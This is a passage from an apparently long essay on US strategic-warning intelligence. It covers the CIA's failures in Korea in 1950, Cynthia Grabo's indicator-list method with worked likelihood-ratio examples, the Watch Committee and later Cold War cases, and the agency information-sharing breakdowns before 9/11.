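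The office also created some of its own problems. Montague says that during its recruiting drive it took "any body able to reach the door". Its analysts drifted into describing events, which was easier than judging what might happen and did not require the departments' agreement. In January 1949 a survey group working for the National Security Council reported that much of the office's output could not be called national estimates. That July the council ordered a small, separate estimates division. Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the third director, left the details to the office, which renamed its existing editors "estimates staffs" and continued as before. Hillenkoetter had not campaigned for the job. In a memorandum that the State Department reprints, Montague recalled that the White House had assumed it was an admiral's turn.

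### The North Korean attack

On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded the South and surprised Washington. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) shows that the CIA had already written about the danger. In October 1948 it called an attack possible as early as 1949. By June 1950 intelligence reports described North Korea clearing civilians from the border, reserving transport for military use and moving infantry and armour forward. A CIA report of 20 June, sent to Truman and the secretaries of state and defense, concluded that North Korea could invade at any time.

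The CIA did not say that North Korea was likely to invade. In a paper of 19 June, it described the country as a Soviet satellite that "exercises no independent initiative". It reasoned that North Korea probably could not destroy the southern government without Soviet or Chinese help, and that Moscow would not provide this because it did not want a general war. The State Department and the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy and Air Force concurred.

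The assumption about Moscow was partly right, since Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, had asked for and received Stalin's approval. The mistake was to think that Stalin would approve an invasion only as part of a world war.

Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025) reports that American codebreakers had made no sustained effort against North Korea before the invasion, because it ranked too low among their priorities. Intercepts might have revealed North Korea's intentions, which the analysts misjudged. The director had no power to change the codebreakers' priorities on his own authority, but it's doubtful that a stronger director would have done so, since the CIA shared the view that made Korea seem unimportant. A central office's ability to reconcile disagreeing agencies didn't help in June 1950, because the agencies agreed. Their formal concurrences only made the mistake look better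 supported.

Hillenkoetter was absent when Truman assembled the National Security Council to deal with the invasion. According to a CIA note on the period, he wrote to the president in August about press reports of the agency's "five major failures".

### The Chinese intervention

American and allied forces recovered, and in October they advanced into North Korea toward the Yalu River, the border with China. This time the evidence was much better. Intercepted messages showed Chinese armies moving to the border region. On 3 October the Indian ambassador in Beijing passed on a warning from Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, that China would intervene if American troops entered the North.

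According to Rose, the CIA judged on 12 October that full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union had decided on global war. On 13 October the Chinese leadership decided to fight even without Soviet support, and its armies were crossing the Yalu at about the same time. After the Chinese armies had smashed several South Korean regiments, the CIA attributed the intervention to China's wish to protect the hydroelectric plants on the river. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, found little support for this theory beyond one or two Chinese broadcasts.

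The agencies did disagree this time. Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's China office, argued from early November that China had large aims. The Defense Department thought the intervention was limited. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo took the Chinese build-up more seriously than the CIA did, but it expected American air power to cripple the Chinese as it had the North Koreans. The comparison was poor because Chinese divisions carried less equipment, moved at night and hid extremely well. In late November the headquarters expected to meet between 70,000 and 100,000 Chinese soldiers. About 300,000 were in Korea, and within days they drove the allied forces into a long retreat.

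Cohen calls this mainly a failure of analysis, since the analysts had enough data to do better. That seems right for the headquarters' judgement of Chinese fighting methods, but in Washington the way intelligence was organised mattered more than he allows. Washington relied on MacArthur's command for most of its basic assessments. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* notes that MacArthur allowed no CIA representative in Tokyo and gave the agency no part in preparing his army's estimates. The Act gave the director the right to inspect departmental intelligence, but MacArthur could still decide what intelligence his command produced.

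Evidence did not move freely inside the CIA either. Thomas Patton, an analyst there in 1950, objected that Rose had written as if everyone could see everything. In *A Personal Perspective* (2002), Patton recalls that only his unit regularly received intercepts. Other analysts could ask to see them but could not cite them in published work. His unit could not count on getting State Department cables or military reports. From July his team of ten produced a weekly summary for Truman of possible signs that the war would spread. In its formal estimates, which the team rarely saw, the CIA was telling the government that a wider war was unlikely, so Truman had the warning signs and the reassurance in separate documents.

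### Smith rebuilds the estimates

General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's wartime chief of staff, replaced Hillenkoetter on 7 October 1950. Three days later he put Montague in charge of producing urgent estimates. On 13 November he announced an Office of National Estimates, in which a staff wrote the drafts and a board of senior people with no administrative work judged them. The first chairman was William Langer, a Harvard historian who had run Donovan's wartime research branch.

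Under the new procedure, the departments helped frame the questions, sent contributions and reviewed the draft with the CIA's staff. Their intelligence chiefs then met under Smith to discuss the text. Smith took personal responsibility for the result, and a chief who disagreed could record a dissent. The wartime staff had proposed essentially the same procedure in 1944. Montague says that on one notable occasion Smith sided with his board against most of the chiefs.

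The new office did badly at first. On 24 November a national estimate found no definitive sign that China had decided on a large offensive, and the offensive began within days. Langer had been running production for only two days, so the failure is little evidence about the design, but it shows that a better procedure could not quickly remove an assumption most participants shared. In December the agencies added a Watch Committee to look specifically for signs of attack.

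Smith did all this without any change in the Act. He had the rank and reputation to make the other chiefs cooperate, and he treated them with respect, which his predecessors had often failed to do. A reform that depends so heavily on one man could easily weaken when he leaves, although the board was still working when Montague wrote in 1971.

Even Smith could not get the Joint Chiefs to share information about American forces when he asked in February 1951 for their papers and cables to guide his estimators. He needed it because, as MacArthur's staff had just shown, nobody could judge what the Chinese army would achieve in Korea without judging what American aircraft could do to it. Cohen notes that intelligence agencies usually avoid comparing enemy forces with their own side's, and that operational staffs guard such comparisons jealously. In September 1951 the National Security Council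 approved Smith's proposal for a special procedure to compare Soviet strength with American defences, but only to estimate how much damage the Soviet Union could do to the continental United States.

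## Indicator lists and warning staffs in the Cold War and after

In 1950 American estimators reasoned about what Moscow and Beijing probably wanted, and they were wrong in June and again in the autumn. A few analysts had meanwhile begun to assume, for the sake of argument, that an enemy had already decided to attack, and to look for the preparations it would have to make. From about 1948 they wrote these preparations down in indicator lists. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes the method in detail. Grabo wrote it in the early 1970s as a textbook for intelligence officers, and it stayed secret for about thirty years.

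### How the method works

Analysts first list the steps an attacker would take. Any country preparing to attack has to supply its troops, move them or put them on alert, and order them forward. Analysts add detail from the particular country's military doctrine and from what it did in its last real crisis. American analysts, for example, learned a great deal about how the Soviet army mobilised from its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, and they revised their lists afterwards. For a danger that has never occurred, such as losing control of an AI system, analysts would have to rely almost entirely on general reasoning.

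The list then goes to the people who collect intelligence, so that they know what to look for. A heading such as "mobilization of manpower" could expand into a dozen or more specific actions. According to Grabo, collectors put the list in the safe and had little reason to take it out again. She thought short lists for a particular city or district would help them more.

Next, analysts watch for departures from normal. This is hard because, by Grabo's reckoning, things are normal about 95% of the time, so an office that received no information could report every day that nothing unusual was happening and nearly always be right. What counts as normal also changes. *A Watchman for All Seasons*, a CIA-published article by Euan Davis, gives the example of Soviet warships in the Mediterranean. The Soviet navy kept no year-round squadron there before 1967 but soon had a permanent one, so analysts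 learned very little from a sighting that would once have worried them.

Finally, somebody has to judge the whole pattern. Grabo preferred a chronology that listed each item under the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. Reports come in late and out of order, so preparations that all began in the same few days can look unrelated until someone lists them by date. Ticking off items on a list, she wrote, "has never produced warning, and it never will." Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and collectors will see only some of those.

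She offered five questions for turning the pattern into a judgement. Is the other country's leadership committed to its aim? Could force achieve that aim, at least in part? Does the country have enough force, or is it building enough? Has it run out of other options? Can it tolerate the risk? If the answer to every question is a firm yes, the chance of an attack is high.

### Telling an attack from an exercise

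Suppose a country masses troops near its neighbour's border and announces an exercise. Grabo's book discusses all the signs in this short list, though a real one would be much longer.

| Sign | Before an attack | Without an attack | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move toward the border | Almost always | Often, for exercises or as a threat | Weak |
| Leaders hold long meetings | Usually | Often, over domestic trouble | Weak |
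| Units stop routine training and return to base | Usually, in a real alert | Seldom | Fairly strong |
| The army takes trucks and drivers from farms at harvest time | Often | Very seldom | Strong |
| The state calls up doctors and collects much more blood | Often | Very seldom | Strong |
| Interpreters and interrogators join front-line units | Often | Almost never | Very strong |

The strong signs are steps that are expensive or disruptive, or that serve no purpose without a war. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour has less damaging ways to do it than taking trucks from its farms during the harvest. Grabo tests a step by asking how rare it is in peacetime, including in crises that ended without fighting.

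A likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing a sign if an attack is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no attack is coming. Analysts multiply their existing odds of an attack by the ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the analysts start with a 10% chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 9. They expect to see troops moving toward the border 90% of the time before an attack and 60% of the time otherwise. Seeing the troops move therefore multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 9, which is a chance of only about 14%. They expect to see interrogators joining front-line units 60% of the time before an attack but only 3% of the time otherwise. Seeing this sign alone would multiply the odds by 20, to 20 to 9, and raise the chance to about 69%. The interrogators are much better evidence than the troop movements, even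 though analysts would see them before fewer attacks.

Failing to see a strong sign is reassuring only if the collectors would probably have seen it had it been there. With the same figures, a report that no interrogators were seen cuts the chance of attack from 10% to about 4%. But suppose the collectors were so poorly placed that they would see interrogators only 6% of the time before an attack and 0.3% of the time otherwise. A sighting would still be 20 times as likely before an attack as otherwise, but the lack of one would lower the chance of attack only to about 9.5%. For this reason Grabo told analysts to avoid writing "we have no evidence that" something had happened when they had little hope of getting such evidence.

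Multiplying several ratios works only if the signs are independent. A single mobilisation order might cause both the call-up of doctors and the blood collection, and an analyst who counted them separately would become too confident.

Researchers later applied this kind of calculation to old cases. By mid-November 1950, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention in Korea. Grabo thought that the analysts who had studied the signs most thoroughly might have said 5 to 1. For Cuba in 1962, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in mid-September, but had shifted to 1 to 1 by early October, a week before the Americans found them.

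Grabo was only mildly enthusiastic about these results. Such studies can leave out the irrelevant and false reports that analysts had to read at the time, and an analyst who dislikes the answer can simply lower the ratios until the answer feels right. She thought the real benefit was that people had to examine every piece of evidence and explain where they disagreed.

### The Watch Committee and its successors

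The Watch Committee of December 1950 grew out of a joint committee that had met at least weekly since shortly after the North Korean invasion and was still called the Joint Intelligence Indications Committee in October. The Watch Committee lasted until 1975. Its main job, in the wording Euan Davis quotes, was to find preparations for "offensive military action in the immediate future" against the United States, its forces abroad or its allies. It mostly watched the Soviet Union, China and their allies. During the 1960s it also followed places such as Laos and the Middle East, where communist governments might exploit a crisis.

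The committee came under the United States Intelligence Board, where the heads of the agencies met. Grabo writes that the committee reported directly to the highest intelligence officials and to policymakers. For most of its existence it also had a full-time staff from several agencies, the National Indications Center, which worked only on warning. Grabo was one of the center's senior researchers. The committee therefore had an explicit duty to warn, which the National Security Act never gave the CIA, and good access to people who could act.

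The committee's power to ask for more evidence was weaker. Grabo describes the warning analyst as urging others to collect more and reminding them of what they have overlooked, not as giving them orders. The committee also saw less of the evidence than its membership suggests. Each agency tended to settle its position beforehand, and the members then discussed those positions instead of the reports.

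Warning analysts had their worst quarrels with the order-of-battle analysts, who kept the official record of where every enemy unit was and would not record a move until they had identified the unit and confirmed its new location. This caution did little harm in peacetime. But in the summer of 1950, many reports described Chinese troops travelling north, and the order-of-battle analysts could not identify the units. They also reviewed the warning committee's reports. Until the end of August they did not let the committee report that any part of China's Fourth Field Army had reached Manchuria, the region next to Korea, and they vetoed the phrase "major elements". They accepted that parts of six armies were there only around 1 October. Grabo estimates that their rules delayed the warning by at least six weeks.

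The same thing happened in Vietnam, where order-of-battle analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments were in the South. Grabo lost many of these arguments and recounts them with some feeling. She also says that later reviews often supported the warning analysts. She proposes a modest remedy, in which a senior official hears both sides and the order-of-battle analysts have no veto.

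In 1975 the government ended the Watch Committee and substantially reduced its research staff, which became the Strategic Warning Staff. The National Intelligence Officer for Warning, one of several national intelligence officers who answered directly to the Director of Central Intelligence, eventually took charge of the work, with much less help than the Watch Committee had.

Over the same years, the main agencies opened alert centres with officers on duty around the clock, and the Defense Department ran a worldwide network of them. These centres pass on new reports quickly. They are less useful for the slow part of the method, because the officer on duty may never have seen the reports from two months earlier that would explain a new one.

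### The record

Between 1950 and 1967 American intelligence had mixed results.

| Case | What analysts saw | What they concluded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Korea, October 1950 | Troops moving north; China's threat to intervene | The warning committee thought it increasingly probable that China had decided against open intervention | American and allied forces met Chinese troops within a week |
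| Berlin, August 1961 | A huge flow of refugees to the West; signs of new controls | East Germany would probably restrict access to the city from outside | It closed the border inside the city |
| Cuba, summer 1962 | Soviet ships carrying troops and weapons | Strategic missiles were unlikely | An American search found them in mid-October |
| Israel and Egypt, June 1967 | Both sides mobilising | Israel could attack first and win, with little or no notice | Israel attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground |

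A colleague of Grabo's claimed that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, since nobody had believed them. The claim can be true only of some individual analysts, because the committee was wrong about China in October, and Grabo, in her chapter on timing, calls the North Korean attack one of the few genuine surprises of the century.

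Berlin is the most awkward case for indicator lists, because warning failed there even though Western intelligence had better sources than anywhere else in the communist world. Looking back, Grabo found almost no evidence that had been ignored, and the evidence analysts did have pointed to the wrong border. An indicator list can be used well and still fail if a government makes its preparations quietly enough.

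There were many warning signs in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Moscow wanted to bring the country's reforming communist government back into line. Soviet units mobilised and moved to the border in early May, although American intelligence missed the call-up of reservists. In late July the Soviet army announced a supply exercise and took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest to bring up supplies. Tourists in Poland reported heavy columns of Soviet troops on the roads. By early August, Poland held eleven or twelve Soviet divisions instead of the usual two, more than even the warning analysts would have believed.

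Around 1 August, American intelligence judged that the Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia. Then the Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders reached a shaky agreement, and nothing happened for several days. American intelligence began to play down the danger, even though the supplies kept coming. The Soviet army and its allies invaded on the night of 20 August.

Euan Davis considers this a reasonable success because the warning staff had said, weeks ahead, that the Soviet Union was militarily prepared to intervene if its leaders thought it necessary. Grabo considers it a failure of judgement because the agencies reported that Moscow could invade but put off saying whether it would, apparently hoping for a final, unmistakable sign. Her reading seems more convincing. Knowing that an army can attack if its government wants it to does little to help an official judge whether it will, and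 some policymakers complained afterwards that the warnings had not been specific enough.

The surprise also distorted later judgments. Many who had dismissed the signs around Czechoslovakia now feared an invasion of Romania. One senior official argued that the agencies should take the worst-case view this time, although there was almost no evidence of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border.

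Grabo lists Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 as a case in which Washington had plenty of signs but too many people would not believe them. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes the American agencies' own review, which called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

Grabo's five questions help explain the mistake but would probably not have prevented it. Egypt was plainly committed to recovering the land it had lost in 1967, force could help, and diplomacy had got nowhere. But Washington, like Israeli intelligence, thought that Egypt was too weak to win and that the risk was therefore too high. Although that military judgement was largely correct, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had calculated that even an unsuccessful attack would get him the political result he wanted. An analyst who asked whether Egypt could win would therefore have been wrongly reassured.

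### Warnings that come too often

Before Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, Hans Oster, secretly told the Dutch nearly every date Hitler set for the attack. Hitler is said to have postponed it 29 times. By the time Oster sent the correct date, a week ahead, the Dutch had heard so many earlier dates that they did not put their forces on alert. Euan Davis adds that the deputy chief of Dutch intelligence reportedly telephoned the German military attaché for reassurance and went home after the attaché's wife reassured him.

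The Dutch source was excellent and his warnings were accurate when he gave them, but other warnings are bad. For at least a year before June 1950, about one report a month gave a date for a North Korean attack, and Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet agents may have planted most of them. An enemy can also wear down the people watching it by repeating a real activity, as Egypt did with its yearly exercises near the Suez Canal.

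In October 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving toward the Plain of Jars, a contested area in northern Laos, and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks. They then dropped it, though they still believed it, because their readers had begun to ask why nothing had happened. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

Grabo concluded that analysts should concentrate on whether an enemy is preparing to attack, because they have a good chance of getting that right. They should give at most a rough range of dates. This protects them from being wrong about the day, but it does not help an official who has to decide how long to keep an army on alert. In 1968, for example, the Soviet army waited more than three months between its first mobilisation and the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

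### Waiting for unambiguous warning

Military planners often hope for a warning so clear that nobody could mistake it. Copple describes a planning session at which American officers agreed that their plan should define "unambiguous warning". After more than ninety minutes they were no closer to a definition and, if anything, disagreed more strongly. She finds that more and more people in Washington, below the most senior ranks, assume such a warning will always come in time for final preparations.

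Two cases are good evidence against that assumption. In 1945 Japanese intelligence watched the Soviet build-up in the Far East for months. It correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack Japan's army in Manchuria and would be ready to do so at any time after 1 August. It learned nothing more before the attack on the night of 8 August. In 2022 American and British intelligence had evidence from Russian troop movements, public threats against Ukraine and finally field hospitals near the border, the kind of medical preparation that Grabo valued. This evidence convinced the American and British governments, but Germany and France still did not believe that Russia would invade.

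Grabo called the opposite claim, that all signs are ambiguous, a disservice to the whole warning system. Full national mobilisation or the release of nuclear weapons to field commanders does not happen in exercises, and an analyst who calls such steps ambiguous misleads the reader. She and Copple can both be right. Some signs show beyond reasonable doubt that a country is preparing for war, but its leaders can still change their minds, so no sign short of the order to attack proves what they will do.

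American planners have recently begun to replace the terms "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" warning with "warning of war" and "warning of attack". Copple thinks the new terms are better but still leave room for wishful thinking. But planning on the assumption that warning will be ambiguous, as she recommends, would mean more alerts for attacks that never come, and the Dutch and Laotian cases suggest that people would lose patience fairly soon.

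### Specialists or everyone

Intelligence officers have long disagreed about whether warning needs its own staff. The CIA's analysis directorate has traditionally held that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that good analysis in general is the best assurance of good warning. The quoted phrase appears in the editor's note to Jack Davis's 2003 paper.

Grabo gives several reasons for having warning specialists. In a crisis, the analysts who follow daily events must read a flood of new reports, write briefings and answer questions, so they have no time to go back over last month's evidence. They also tend to report what is new, so when an enemy has finished most of its preparations and is waiting, they have less to report and their readers may think the danger has passed. Knowing a country well does not prevent misjudgment either. The old China experts were the most resistant to the idea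 that China would enter the Korean War, and the experts on the Soviet Union were the least willing to believe that it would put missiles in Cuba.

But a person whose job is to worry is easy to ignore. Grabo complains that colleagues saw warning analysts as alarmists who had to justify their salaries. Euan Davis, who defended the warning staff, denied that its work had any "peculiar mystique" and described the warning analyst as an ordinary analyst told to read the same reports for signs of a threat. If that is right, a good manager could give any analyst the same instruction. The Watch Committee's mistakes also show that a specialist body can share everyone else's assumptions.

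Most of the evidence in favor of using warning specialists comes from the specialists themselves, and nobody has tested the two systems against each other. But the general doctrine is weak at assigning responsibility. If every analyst has a duty to warn, no particular analyst has failed when no warning comes, and none has time set aside for the old reports. A small staff at least gives somebody that time. The two arrangements can exist together, as they did from 1950 to 1975, when the agencies kept doing their own warning alongside the committee.

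Most of the warning specialists were gone by 9/11. James Williams, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in the foreword to Grabo's book that few of the experts who had learned to provide warning during the Cold War remained. About a decade later, the agency made preventing strategic surprise a goal of its five-year plan, Small Wars Journal reported. The debate continues over whether warning is a distinct discipline or a mindset, and Proctor (2024), a study of writing on the subject, has separate headings for the two views.

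Grabo herself had conceded in 1987 that subject experts could do most of the analysis for newer dangers such as drug trafficking and terrorism. She still wanted specialist warning staffs for the classic problem of an army preparing to attack, where the evidence comes from many fields at once.

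## Following a lead across agencies: the months before 9/11

In January 2000 the CIA watched several al-Qaeda members meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. Two of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, soon flew on to California, and in September 2001 they helped carry out the attacks. The CIA had a name, photographs and a passport number about twenty months ahead, while the officials who missed Pearl Harbor had a few ambiguous messages about a place. CIA officers didn't need to understand the plot to see that the FBI should have the CIA's information too.

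### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, analysed messages associated with three men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials suspected they might belong to "an operational cadre". The 9/11 Commission later found that the NSA could have identified Nawaf from its own database. With his surname, the State Department could have found that he had received an American visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Khalid. The CIA needed this information to follow him. But no agency asked the NSA to identify him, and the NSA thought its job was to answer other agencies' questions, not to research identities on its own initiative.

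The CIA did better with Mihdhar. Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), a study of the CIA and the FBI before the attacks, reports that by the end of the meeting the CIA had his photograph, full name and passport number, and knew that he held a multiple-entry American visa. The State Department needed his name for its watchlist, which embassies and border officials used to spot suspected terrorists, and the FBI needed it to look for him inside the country. The CIA did not put him on the list or tell the FBI about the visa.

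Zegart attributes this to habit. The CIA had spent forty years watching the Soviet Union and had seldom needed to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States, and one employee said it was "not incumbent" even on the unit that tracked Osama bin Laden to put such people on the list. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, disagreed in *Intelligent Design*, a 2008 review for Foreign Affairs. He wrote that the CIA had well-established watchlisting procedures, used them often and failed to apply them here. Zegart's notes partly support both views. The CIA had issued general guidance on watchlisting in December 1999, a month before the meeting, but it gave its officers no formal training, and they did not agree on how suspicious a person had to be to go on the list.

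The men then flew to Bangkok, and the CIA's alert arrived too late for officials there to follow them from the airport. On 12 January the head of the bin Laden unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, perhaps without knowing that the men had left. Two days later he told them that officials were still tracking the suspects, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

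In March officials in Bangkok reported Hazmi's full name and his flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable, but none of them acted on it or told the FBI. The officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work.

The CIA had another chance in January 2001, while it was helping the FBI investigate al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in Yemen the previous October. An informant shared by the two agencies recognised Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This connected Mihdhar to a case that FBI agents were already working on, but the agents did not learn of the identification until after 9/11. The 9/11 Commission found no hostility behind this. The CIA officer and his FBI colleague were friends, but the informant spoke almost no English and the officer usually did not translate for his colleague.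 The identification went into an internal CIA report that the FBI could not see.

In May a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reread the old cables, including those about the visa and the flight. He was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia and did not ask whether either man was in the United States. He later said the CIA played a "zone defense", concentrating on places, while the FBI went after particular people. John worked at the FBI and could search the CIA's databases, so he already had the access reformers usually ask for.

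### The wall between intelligence and criminal cases

The FBI ran criminal investigations to bring cases to trial, and intelligence investigations to find out what foreign governments and terrorists were doing. In an intelligence investigation, it could seek a special warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It had to show that the target was probably an agent of a foreign power, which an ordinary criminal warrant did not require. Restrictions known as the "wall" limited the passing of intelligence information to criminal prosecutors, who might otherwise have used FISA as a short cut in ordinary cases. The NSA also marked some reports as not to be shared with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office.

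On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, "Jane", showed three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the New York agents investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked why someone had been following these men. Jane had read NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, which the agents would have recognised from an earlier case, but she did not tell them about it because of the markings on the reports.

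A CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. He also said nothing, because he believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he knew anything. The markings on the NSA's reports explain Jane's silence but not the analyst's, and the wall does not explain why the CIA failed to tell the FBI about the visa in January 2000. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

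John had suggested that "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the bin Laden unit, review the Kuala Lumpur cables in her free time. She began on 24 July. On 21 August she found the report of Hazmi's flight and understood at once why it mattered. The next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country again in July. The two men went onto the State Department's watchlist on 24 August, nineteen months after the CIA learned of Mihdhar's visa.

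On 28 August, Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar. She wanted the search to start quickly, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office thirty days. One of the Cole agents asked to join the search. Jane replied that the wall kept criminal investigators out and that he should destroy his copy of the request. She then reported that the FBI's national security lawyers agreed with her. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die".

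The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The FBI wanted Mihdhar in connection with the Cole bombing, so agents could have looked for him under their existing criminal case. The NSA had approved giving its information to the criminal agent. In practice, a restriction on what prosecutors could learn kept experienced agents from looking for a suspect.

The New York office gave the search for Mihdhar to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel named on Mihdhar's entry form, and on 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles. Zegart reports that on the same night another FBI agent requested a public records search and had Mihdhar's correct San Diego address within hours. Mihdhar had left California the year before, so the address may not have led directly to him, but Hazmi was also listed in the San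 Diego telephone directory.

Some FBI witnesses thought that even if agents had found the two men, they could only have followed them onto the planes. The Commission disagreed, since the government could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case. Still, investigators who started in late August would have needed luck to find them in time. Holding them also might not have stopped the plot, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had already adapted when other recruits failed to get into the country.

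### Phoenix and Minneapolis

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and to New York that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He suggested compiling a list of the schools, contacting them, checking their students' visas and discussing the theory with other intelligence agencies. The managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after 9/11. He was more worried about bombs on planes than about suicide pilots, and the Commission doubted that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot.

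A month later the FBI office in Minneapolis investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but was paying to learn on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officials arrested him for overstaying his visa. The local agents suspected a hijacking and wanted a FISA warrant to search his computer, but headquarters didn't think the agents could connect him to a foreign power. Ahmed Ressam, whom a customs officer had caught in December 1999 with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport, was already cooperating with investigators and could have made the connection. After the attacks, he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps.

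On 23 August, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded the case as the FBI's and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director first heard of it on 11 September. FBI headquarters handled the Phoenix memo, the Minneapolis case and the search for Mihdhar separately that summer. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), the FBI had no effective programme of analysis before the attacks.

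### Who was supposed to direct the effort

When the Commission asked who had managed the Kuala Lumpur case, it got several answers. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying operations, said that everyone involved was responsible, above all the officers in the field. Relying on field officers had worked well for operations in one country, but these suspects moved through three countries in about a week. Pavitt also said that the Counterterrorist Center was supposed to manage all the moving parts. The center's director remembered the case as one of many. The head of the bin Laden unit did not think it was his job to direct others, and he recalled that his staff were worn out after the alert over possible millennium attacks.

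No one at the White House was coordinating the domestic agencies either. Condoleezza Rice, the national security advisor, and her deputy did not believe it was their job. They relied on a counterterrorism group under Richard Clarke, but that group did not tell the domestic agencies how to respond to the threats of 2001. Agencies working overseas knew what to do and closed embassies or moved forces, but there was no plan at home. Intelligence agencies were watching for attacks abroad and the FBI was waiting for signs of terrorist cells already in the country, so no one was looking for foreigners who would come to attack inside the United States.

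Tenet had tried to mobilise the agencies much earlier. On 4 December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, he wrote in a memo that "we are at war" and that he wanted no people or resources spared. He addressed it to CIA officials and to his deputy for the wider intelligence community, who faxed a version to the heads of the main agencies. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought that they were already doing all they could and that Tenet meant the other agencies.

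Tenet could not simply order the other agencies to move money and people. By Zegart's account, he controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget, and the secretary of defense controlled the rest. But the memo changed little even at the CIA, which Tenet did control. He and Pavitt told the Commission that their strategy was to rebuild the whole agency after years of cuts, which they expected to help counterterrorism along with everything else. On 11 September the center had five analysts assigned to bin Laden. A more powerful director might have got the NSA to shift money and people, but he would still have had to put al-Qaeda ahead of other work.

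### Zegart's count of failed reforms

Zegart thinks these mistakes had organisational causes that Washington had known about for years. To test this, she looked at what happened to reform proposals between 1991 and 2001. She started with fourteen reports listed by the congressional inquiry into 9/11, removed seven that were classified, appeared too late or dealt with agencies outside her study, and added five others. For each recommendation, she consulted documents and interviewed people who had worked on the report or in the agency concerned. She required at least two sources and, when they disagreed, took the answer more favourable to the agencies.

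The twelve reports made 514 recommendations whose fate she could establish, of which 340 concerned intelligence.

| What happened by 11 September 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successes only called for further study. In *9/11*, a blog post about hindsight, Zegart (2007) adds that 84% of the proposals addressed four problems that the later inquiries also identified: sharing information, working as a team, setting priorities and recruiting human sources. This is good evidence that people had noticed the weaknesses before the attacks.

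The count is weaker evidence that the agencies were unable to adapt. It gives a minor proposal the same weight as a major one, and Pillar objects that Zegart never considers whether some of the ideas were mediocre or misguided. It is also not obvious that 10% is a low rate for commission reports. But lack of time does not explain the result, because only 59 of the 340 recommendations came from reports published in 1999 or later. Even if agencies had ignored all of those, they would still have ignored 209 of the 281 older ones, or about 74%.

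### Pillar's case for the Counterterrorist Center

Pillar argues that responsibility for counterterrorism was assigned before 9/11. In his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Paul R. Pillar to the Joint Inquiry* (Pillar, 2002), he describes how the CIA created its Counterterrorist Center in 1986, putting analysts and operations officers together for the first time on such a scale. The center later added more people from the FBI and other agencies and set up the bin Laden unit. In *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer* (Pillar, 2021), he recalls that when he was deputy chief, the center's other deputy was a senior FBI agent in the office next to his. He blames the failures of communication on "too-full in-boxes" rather than a lack of channels.

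Pillar also says that the agencies gave strategic warning. A 1995 national estimate dealt entirely with foreign terrorist threats inside the United States and named civil aviation as an attractive target. CIA and FBI specialists then briefed the airline industry to persuade it to spend more on security. In early 2001 the agencies' annual threat assessment ranked bin Laden's group first among threats to the country. He thinks the agencies lacked tactical warning of the 9/11 plot, which is very hard to get when the plotters are a small, secretive group.

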